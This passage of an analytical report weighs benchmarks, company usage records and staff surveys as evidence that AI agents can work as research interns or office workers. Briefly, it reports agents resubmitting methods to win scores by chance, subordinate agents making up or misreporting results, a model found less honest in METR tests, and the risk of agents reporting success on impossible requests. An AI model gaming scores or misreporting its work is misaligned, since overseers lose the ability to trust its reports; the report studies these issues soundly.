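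The 38% is probably too pessimistic. The APEX-Agents judge made no mistakes when it graded the experts' 480 reference answers, so its errors seem to fall mainly on unclear answers. DAYJOB's judge can also open the files and redo calculations. Some of the failures recorded on DAYJOB may still be grading errors, and comparing the judge's grades with human graders' would show how many.

A judge might also be too lenient towards models from its own family. Gemini 3 Flash graded APEX-Agents and came first on it, and DAYJOB's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is an earlier version of the model that came first there. Vidgen and colleagues checked APEX-Agents for this bias and found that the judge had wrongly passed Gemini 3 Flash on one criterion out of 84, much the same rate as for other models. For JobBench, Li and colleagues compared a cheap judge with a stronger, more expensive one and found that the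 scores differed by at most 0.7 points. This shows that the cheaper judge is an adequate substitute, but both could make the same mistakes.

### Better assistants or fewer jobs

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed how realistic GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are. All three use one-shot tasks that have self-contained instructions and don't depend on a company's wider policies or strategy. APEX-Agents is messier than the other two because its worlds include duplicate files and unfinished projects, but Brand and Burnham could not say how closely this resembles a real office.

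They concluded that AI systems would become more useful as their scores rose, but would serve more as assistants for isolated tasks than as "drop-in replacements for entire jobs". They expected professionals to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already did. The top score on APEX-Agents was then 30%. It is now above 80% on the revised version, so their conclusion can be compared with what the same systems do elsewhere.

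One model's results on the newer tests support it. The APEX-Agents score for Opus 5.5 comes from Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page in October:

| Benchmark | Time a professional would need | Criteria per task | Full completion by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | About 1.5 hours (original version) | About 4 (original version) | 73.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Days or weeks for the projects behind the tasks | Varies; mostly marked by program | 43.4% |
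| DAYJOB, healthcare | 13.6 hours | Median 47.5 | 24.7% |
| DAYJOB, finance | 16.6 hours | Median 57.5 | 23.9% |

An agent can evidently do well on specific questions and still fail most longer, vaguer assignments. We can't tell from the table whether length, vagueness or the number of criteria matters most, because DAYJOB differs from APEX-Agents in all three. Even DAYJOB's longer, vaguer tasks are one-shot.

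Mercor's own survey also supports the conclusion. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spent their working hours. Core activities, such as financial modelling and legal research, took up 47% of their time. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that completed 84% of core work without needing to be checked would cover about 40% of the week. This estimate is generous, because core work also includes presentations and talking to clients, which APEX-Agents doesn't test.

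But agents can reduce the number of jobs without fully replacing anyone. Suppose agents halve the time each of ten analysts spends on core work, even after counting the time spent checking. That saves almost a quarter of each analyst's hours, so eight analysts could do the work of ten. The bank might take on more work instead of cutting staff, and no one can predict from a benchmark which it will do. Brand and Burnham's conclusion is about whether a system could take over a whole job, not how many people an employer would still hire.

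This conclusion is also less secure for junior staff, because the people in Mercor's survey averaged almost 11 years' experience. A first-year analyst probably attends fewer client meetings and spends more of her day on requests like the one about the P/E ratio, so APEX-Agents may cover more of her job than of her manager's.

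## Tests on research tasks

OpenAI's intern works in AI research, and several tests resemble that job more closely than office tasks do. They differ mainly in how much of the task people define before the agent starts. The most defined test gives the agent a program and a number to improve, while the least defined ones leave it to decide what would count as a good answer.

### Speeding up a program

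Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

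The fourfold and 52-fold speed-ups both measure how fast the code runs, so dividing one by the other does not show that the model does the work of 13 researchers. Speed-ups multiply, so a fourfold speed-up is two doublings and a 52-fold speed-up is 5.7. If every doubling took a researcher the same two to four hours, she would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours. More likely, she would find the easy improvements first and need longer for each later one, and she might never reach 52-fold. Anthropic gives no human time for a 52-fold speed-up.

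The multiple also depends on how slow the code was at the start. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote and warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on code that was already heavily optimised. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models a version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

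METR estimates that a 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, much of it spent on ideas that fail. On that estimate, Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain would take a person about 24 hours, three to six times as long as a researcher would need for the fourfold speed-up on Anthropic's task. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain, but a small percentage gain can take more work than a large speed-up.

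Even a genuine 52-fold speed-up helps only with the part of a project that researchers spend waiting for that code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect on the whole project:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time that the code takes, and s is how many times faster the code becomes. If training runs take up a fifth of the project's time and become 52 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.24 times as fast. Even if the runs were instantaneous, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

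The test is still useful for comparing models with each other and with a person working on the same code. Supervisors ask interns to speed up slow scripts, and Mythos Preview would evidently do this very well.

### A research problem with a score

In another Anthropic project, agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a good part of the practical problem remained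 unsolved.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. These include deception, invented claims, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks would be used but never saw the test questions.

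On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of another gets 20%, and a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero. It also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

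The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not tried to improve on, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the scoring program.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to other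 abilities.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each. A researcher who learned that her first idea had failed might soon have thought of a better one.

Taking the best of 150 results also makes the agents look better than they are, since some methods score well by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating and excluded them all. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

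The comparison does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, plus the computation for training. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

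In a further experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs reached similar scores, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. But people had already guided the agents a great deal by choosing the failures and the benchmarks. Their decision to use several varied benchmarks for each failure was one of the most important in the project, because when the agents optimised for only one, their methods did not generalise.

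In a smaller trial that was closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The seven-point gap probably understates how far Sonnet 5's work fell short of Anthropic's, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve that audit score, while Anthropic's training had many other aims.

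### Questions without a score

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a failed method gets a low score, but much research has no benchmark that would show whether an answer is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this makes automated alignment research risky even if the agents are trying to help, because their results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

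In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less tidy questions like these. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper answering it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, in which the agent cannot find the answer online and the graders have spent months on the same question.

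One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. A hospital might use such a model to predict which patients will need to come back. If the hospital starts to treat much older patients, the predictions may become unreliable, and a good detector would warn the staff.

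Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model usage, separate credit for graphics processors, and web access. The agents completed all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The team repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts, but did not help with the research itself.

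The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on unfamiliar data got a 1.

The personas agent studied five main traits that seemed hand-picked, used a small training set without justifying its size, and relied on a measure that may have been circular. David Africa, an author of the original paper, called the agent's methods "bizarre". The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

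The other agent considered six approaches to detecting unfamiliar data and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, described the argument as a "proof by example" fallacy. The failure of six approaches does not show that every approach would fail, and the small tests may have been too limited to rule out even those six.

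Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But when those hypotheses ran into problems, the agents moved on to narrower and less interesting claims instead of looking for better data or designing a stronger test, as a researcher might have done.

The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. One of these reviewers, part of the agents' own scaffold, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the reviews listed the most serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. A supervisor could have helped a lot by telling the agent to fix the data first and ignore the rest.

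Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so lack of resources doesn't explain the failures. They also ignored some simple instructions. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

The agents were more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol had been in METR's tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a stronger case. Subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. A supervisor could presumably have relied on the agents' reports of what they had done, but would still have had to judge whether the work was worth doing.

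The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex to check whether the scaffold was to blame. That agent did find a real data set containing the kind of change it was supposed to detect, but its experiments were too small to support its conclusions. It made no new contribution and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Chen and colleagues' agents also ran on Opus 4.8 and worked for days. Having a score is a likely reason the same model did so much better there, but not the only possible one, since the scaffolds and topics also differed. The alignment agents could try 150 methods because a program showed them after each attempt whether they had improved. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment.

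### Tests of research judgment

Anthropic has tried to measure separately how well models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. This copy judged the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

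These rates would be misleading as a comparison with human judgment, because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% of an even mix, but the mix in real research is unknown. Researchers would benefit most from the suggestions just before making a mistake, but they can't predict when they will make one.

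The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that their judgment improved between November 2025 and April 2026, at least as rated by a judge from the same model family.

METR added judgment tasks to its November 2026 evaluations. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Designing an evaluation means deciding which ability is worth measuring and how to keep an agent that lacks it from passing. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to an intern, who may have to propose a small study or judge whether a paper's argument holds up.

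Accounts of the first task seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's report, writes that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is somewhat lower than actual usefulness, such as a design good enough to discuss. In that case, models have improved considerably but still haven't produced an evaluation that METR's staff would want, and "borderline useful" would be too generous a description.

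Progress on such tasks will be harder to follow than progress on coding. Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in their title. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the evaluations, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks with no clear way to check the results.

### Which parts of research the tests cover

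Each test leaves different decisions to the agent and so covers a different part of what an intern might do:

| Test | What people decide beforehand | What the agent decides | Similar work for an intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | The program, the goal and the checks | How to make the code faster | Speeding up a slow script |
| Automated alignment researchers | The failure, the benchmarks and the limits on training | Which methods to try, and in what order | Improving a known score over several days |
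| Shadow evaluations | The question and the standard for a good paper | Hypotheses, data, experiments, changes of course and the written argument | An independent project, normally with a supervisor |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The problem and all the work so far | One next step | Suggesting what to try next |
| METR's evaluation design | The kind of product wanted | What to measure and how | Proposing a small study |

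The first two tests fit OpenAI's definition of an intern best, because people have already defined the tasks clearly. The strong results on these tests support the claim that agents can carry out such tasks, including some that would take a person days. The shadow evaluations are closer to the work of the independent researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by 2028.

Two rejected papers are weak evidence of how often agents would fail at open research. If agents could write an acceptable paper on three questions out of four, both papers would still fail about 6% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also chose questions from ambitious conference papers, and an agent might do better on more routine questions.

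The agents' logs are more informative than the two scores. The same faults appeared in five runs, counting two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. However, all five runs used the same two questions, and the same team interpreted the logs. Some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They disclose this and have released much of the material so that others can check it. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. Such biases could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but they wouldn't explain a false inference from six failed attempts or a paper that exceeded the page limit.

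The study also has no human baseline, because nobody gave a person the same question, budget and six days. The original authors had worked for months, and many interns would fail under the agent's conditions too. Interns also normally have someone to talk to, and OpenAI's definition allows human direction, which Kirgis and colleagues deliberately left out. A closer test of the intern claim would let a researcher speak to the agent for half an hour each day, and give an intern the same question and half-hour. If the agent then produced an acceptable paper, the researcher's notes would show how many of the important decisions she had made.

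## Records of agent use inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Researchers at AI companies already direct agents every day, and the companies keep records of this use. The recorded tasks have an advantage over most benchmark tasks because someone needed the work done. But nobody timed a person doing them or defined success in advance, so the companies have to estimate afterwards how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded.

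### How much researchers use agents

When OpenAI announced its research intern on 6 September 2026, most of its evidence was about spending and volume, as Gear Live (2026) pointed out. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

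None of these figures measures success. An agent that spends eight hours looking for a bug adds one workday to the total whether or not it finds the bug. The dollar figures also depend on prices. In OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily use stayed at around $150 from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Simon Willison, a programmer who posted the chart on his blog, guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right and that model cost more to run, part of the rise came from higher prices.

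Growth rates look dramatic because researchers used agents so little at first. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise since December in output for the typical research employee, but nobody at OpenAI claims that research sped up nearly that much.

Use kept growing in the autumn. OpenAI put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 in October, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Infobae reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That figure isn't directly comparable with August's 3.1, which was per human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents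 at once and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

A decline in requests for help is more informative. During 2026, OpenAI's researchers posted less and less in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical support. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers probably would not have asked their colleagues less often if the agents' answers were mostly useless.

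OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than real choices would be.

### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reads and categorizes records of work, to group tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person and to judge whether the agent doing the work had succeeded. If a researcher had asked why a training run kept crashing, for example, the classifier might estimate three hours of human work and then look for evidence that the run had later worked. From January to July, success rates generally rose across task lengths.

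The rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier finds 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. It may well be below 57%, since a researcher who gives up on a failed attempt may close the session without leaving evidence that the attempt failed. OpenAI's post does not give the number of uncertain cases.

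OpenAI also left points off its chart of success over time if they came from fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This is a sensible way to avoid noisy results, but it is most likely to remove uncommon kinds of work, which probably include tasks that take several days.

Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

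A human intern would usually need some help with a day's work too, so one correction in eight hours is not a bad result. But an intervention could be anything from a reminder to use the newer data file to the idea that solved the problem. The researcher might also have spent an hour reading the agent's code before making a one-line correction. To compare the agent with an intern, we would need to know how many times people intervened and how long they spent doing it.

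### What changed by October

OpenAI's update of 18 November reported that, from March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI describes these as tasks that agents complete "on their own".

The rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Those for individual tasks below come from OpenAI and iXBT's article, and those for broader categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

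| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, as a whole | 69% |
| Analysis, as a whole | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, a change in what researchers delegate can raise the average even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring runs and writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement.

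The success rates could also understate how much the agents had improved. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. The understatement would occur if they also gave agents harder problems of the same length. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could have its newest model attempt a fixed sample of March's requests.

According to TechRadar, apparently finished assignments sometimes contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Such a task can still count as complete, because the classifier can mark it as a failure only if it finds evidence of the mistake.

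### How little planning researchers delegate

For its September post, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations and hardware.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
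6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January, code for research and infrastructure made up most of the output. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction".

OpenAI measured this share in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and produce. This measure probably understates planning, because an agent can recommend stopping an experiment in one sentence, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. An agent could make half of a project's important decisions and still produce very little planning text.

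Interviews for the November update are better evidence that people still do most of the planning. OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. The second model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on the day of the update. Researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

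These answers depend on memory, and people may be reluctant to credit a tool with their best idea. But the same bias should affect both models, so the difference between them is still interesting. Some pretraining researchers discussed ideas with Codex as they would with a junior colleague, which goes beyond OpenAI's definition of an intern.

Researchers also complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality output that needed careful review before anyone scaled it up. Even so, one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

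### Google's records

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as a model for "real-world coding", among other uses (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google released with it a chart of agents' success on its own staff's tasks, much like OpenAI's but for a single period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads the chart as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes.

Google also gave examples of what the model had achieved inside the company. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists a 40% cut in the resources that one quantum algorithm needed, compared with a published baseline, and memory savings of more than 300 tebibytes in Google's data centres. Google chose these examples, and we can't tell from them how many attempts failed. Some employees doubted that the model's benchmark scores matched its practical ability and described its programming as uneven,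 according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, is much more restrained than OpenAI's announcement. Two of its main findings are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The second finding is compatible with OpenAI's definition of a research intern, so Google could have published similar logs and made the same claim.

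### Naam's argument

Naam argues from these records that extrapolations from METR's chart badly misrepresent real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after raising that figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR measured, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule still holds for newer models, their 80% horizons should be roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one he finds there, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long. He adds that slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon is widening the gap.

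We can check this roughly with the success rates that OpenAI published. The table below treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8-hour tasks and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7-hour tasks, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. It then draws METR's curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
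| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Success on a 24-hour task from the curve | 3% | 17% |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure. The match is partly luck, because he adjusted his data while this calculation uses unadjusted data, and a curve through two points is imprecise. Changing each October rate by half a percentage point can move the result by several minutes. Still, the match suggests that his figure is roughly the right size.

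The table also shows how much his conclusion about growth depends on the 80% threshold. The 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. It doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months Faisal reports for METR's newer measurements. Agents apparently became much better at long tasks but still weren't close to reliable on short ones. The slow growth at 80% matters more to an employer who can't easily check the work, while one who can quickly spot a failure benefits from the rise at 50%.

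### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Part of the difference may come from whose working speed the companies and METR use to measure task length. Naam cites estimates that experts are up to ten times as fast as METR's programmers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would take, a 16-minute task might take METR's programmers 160 minutes. The gaps would then shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold, which is equivalent to six or seven months of progress at METR's recent pace.

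Naam knows about this difference and replies that the gaps are far larger than tenfold. He is right, but several smaller causes could account for the rest. The correction for familiarity could also be much less than tenfold, since OpenAI describes its task length only as the estimated time "a human would take". If the classifier estimates how long a newcomer would take, no correction is needed.

Impossible requests have a large effect on the measured 80% horizon. Every task in METR's suite should have a solution, but a researcher may ask for a file that no longer exists or a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones completes only 72% of the total. On the rough curve for October, success is 72% at 32 minutes, so excluding the impossible requests would by itself double the 80% horizon. Naam has made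 a similar correction and says it doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The correction makes the comparison with METR's suite fairer, but it is less appropriate for a comparison with interns, because supervisors give interns vague and impossible requests too. A good intern says so early. An agent that works for hours on an impossible request and then reports success has failed at part of an intern's job.

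Researchers also choose what to delegate, so their agents' tasks are not a random sample of research work. Some probably keep the hardest work for themselves, which would raise the agents' success rate. But a researcher running 16 agents may also give one of them a long shot that she wouldn't have tried herself. If it fails, the success rate falls even though she has lost little. The records don't show which effect is larger.

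Finally, errors by the classifier would make agents look less reliable on short tasks than they are. If it misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a perfect agent would appear to succeed 90% of the time, and an agent with a true success rate of 87.5% would appear to succeed 80% of the time. Errors in the estimates of task length have a similar effect. Some hard three-hour tasks are counted as 15-minute tasks and lower the success rate for short tasks, while some easy short tasks are counted as long ones and raise the rate for long tasks. The errors that shorten the 80% horizon could therefore also make the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours too high.

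Naam's basic point still holds after these corrections. The nine-hour 80% horizon that the extrapolation implies for OpenAI's models is a poor guide to how they handle ordinary requests inside OpenAI. But the 33-fold gap reflects different human baselines, different kinds of tasks and measurement error as well as any real weakness of the agents, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

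### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude can do at various levels of independence. At the level called AL4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of work at this level had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Infobae notes that no task Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

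The index is useful because it covers the company's work as a whole, not just the requests researchers chose to give an agent. An 80% success rate on delegated tasks would mean little if researchers delegated only a twentieth of their work. But the index gives no success rate by task length, so we can't compare it with OpenAI's results. We also can't conclude that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers, since a person still supervises every task Claude leads and may have to finish it.

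Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may be too lenient, a concern that also applies to the judges of some office benchmarks. The February result slightly reduces this concern, because a rater lenient enough to produce most of August's 26% should have produced more than 1% in February under the same rules. This argument fails if Anthropic changed the rater between the two months, or if newer models are better at making work look independent. A sample rated by people who don't know the date of the work would be a better check.

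Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. METR has since investigated how much AI speeds up research at the company, but the index by itself measures only who does the work. The work Claude leads also falls well short of Anthropic's old entry-level researcher threshold, because people still supervised all of it.

### Whether the records establish OpenAI's claim

The easy part of OpenAI's definition requires a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The records support the claim that agents meet this requirement, with reservations about the classifier. By October, agents were completing nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and most monitoring tasks and technical questions.

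The November rates may understate what agents can do under the definition, which allows human direction. If the 35% rate on tasks of four to eight hours excludes every success that needed an intervention, and more than half of all successes still needed one, as they did in the months to July, then agents and researchers together would have completed more than 70% of these tasks. The real figure may be lower, because agents probably needed less help by October.

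The hard part of the definition requires some of the tasks to take a skilled researcher a few days. The longest tasks for which OpenAI highlighted results, in either September or November, take four to eight hours. The rough curve implies that an agent would have a 17% chance of completing a three-day task without help in October and only a 3% chance in March, but it extends well beyond the data. The records OpenAI presented in September stopped in July.

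A few well-documented successes on three-day tasks would be enough to meet the definition. OpenAI very likely has some, given how many agents its researchers run and what agents have done in other tests. But it has not published enough to establish the claim from its own records. Most people would take "intern" to mean a worker who usually finishes such tasks, and the records do not support that stronger reading. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the success rate for tasks of 16 hours or more, the time researchers spent on each one, and a human check of the classifier's verdicts.

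## Staff surveys and outside reviews at Anthropic

Records of separate tasks can't show whether an agent could do a whole job. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its entry-level researcher threshold, so it asked its employees whether the model could do such a job.

### Why the automated tests no longer helped

Anthropic's test suites cover pieces of AI research, such as training a language model, forecasting time series and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. A model that fails at these can hardly do a researcher's job, so the tests could settle the question while models were failing them. A high score doesn't establish that a model can do the job, because the suites leave out many parts of it.

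Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its report on the new model and how it performed in testing, states that the model had "roughly reached" the scores below which Anthropic could rule the threshold out. Anthropic relied instead on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on the staff survey.

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It counted the model as below the threshold if most of the employees surveyed thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it boosted their work less than threefold. The outcome would have been the same if a quarter of them had thought the model could do the job.

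### Sixteen employees and one question

Sixteen employees answered the survey on Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4) within three months. Five of the sixteen did not choose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its risk report that month, it wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

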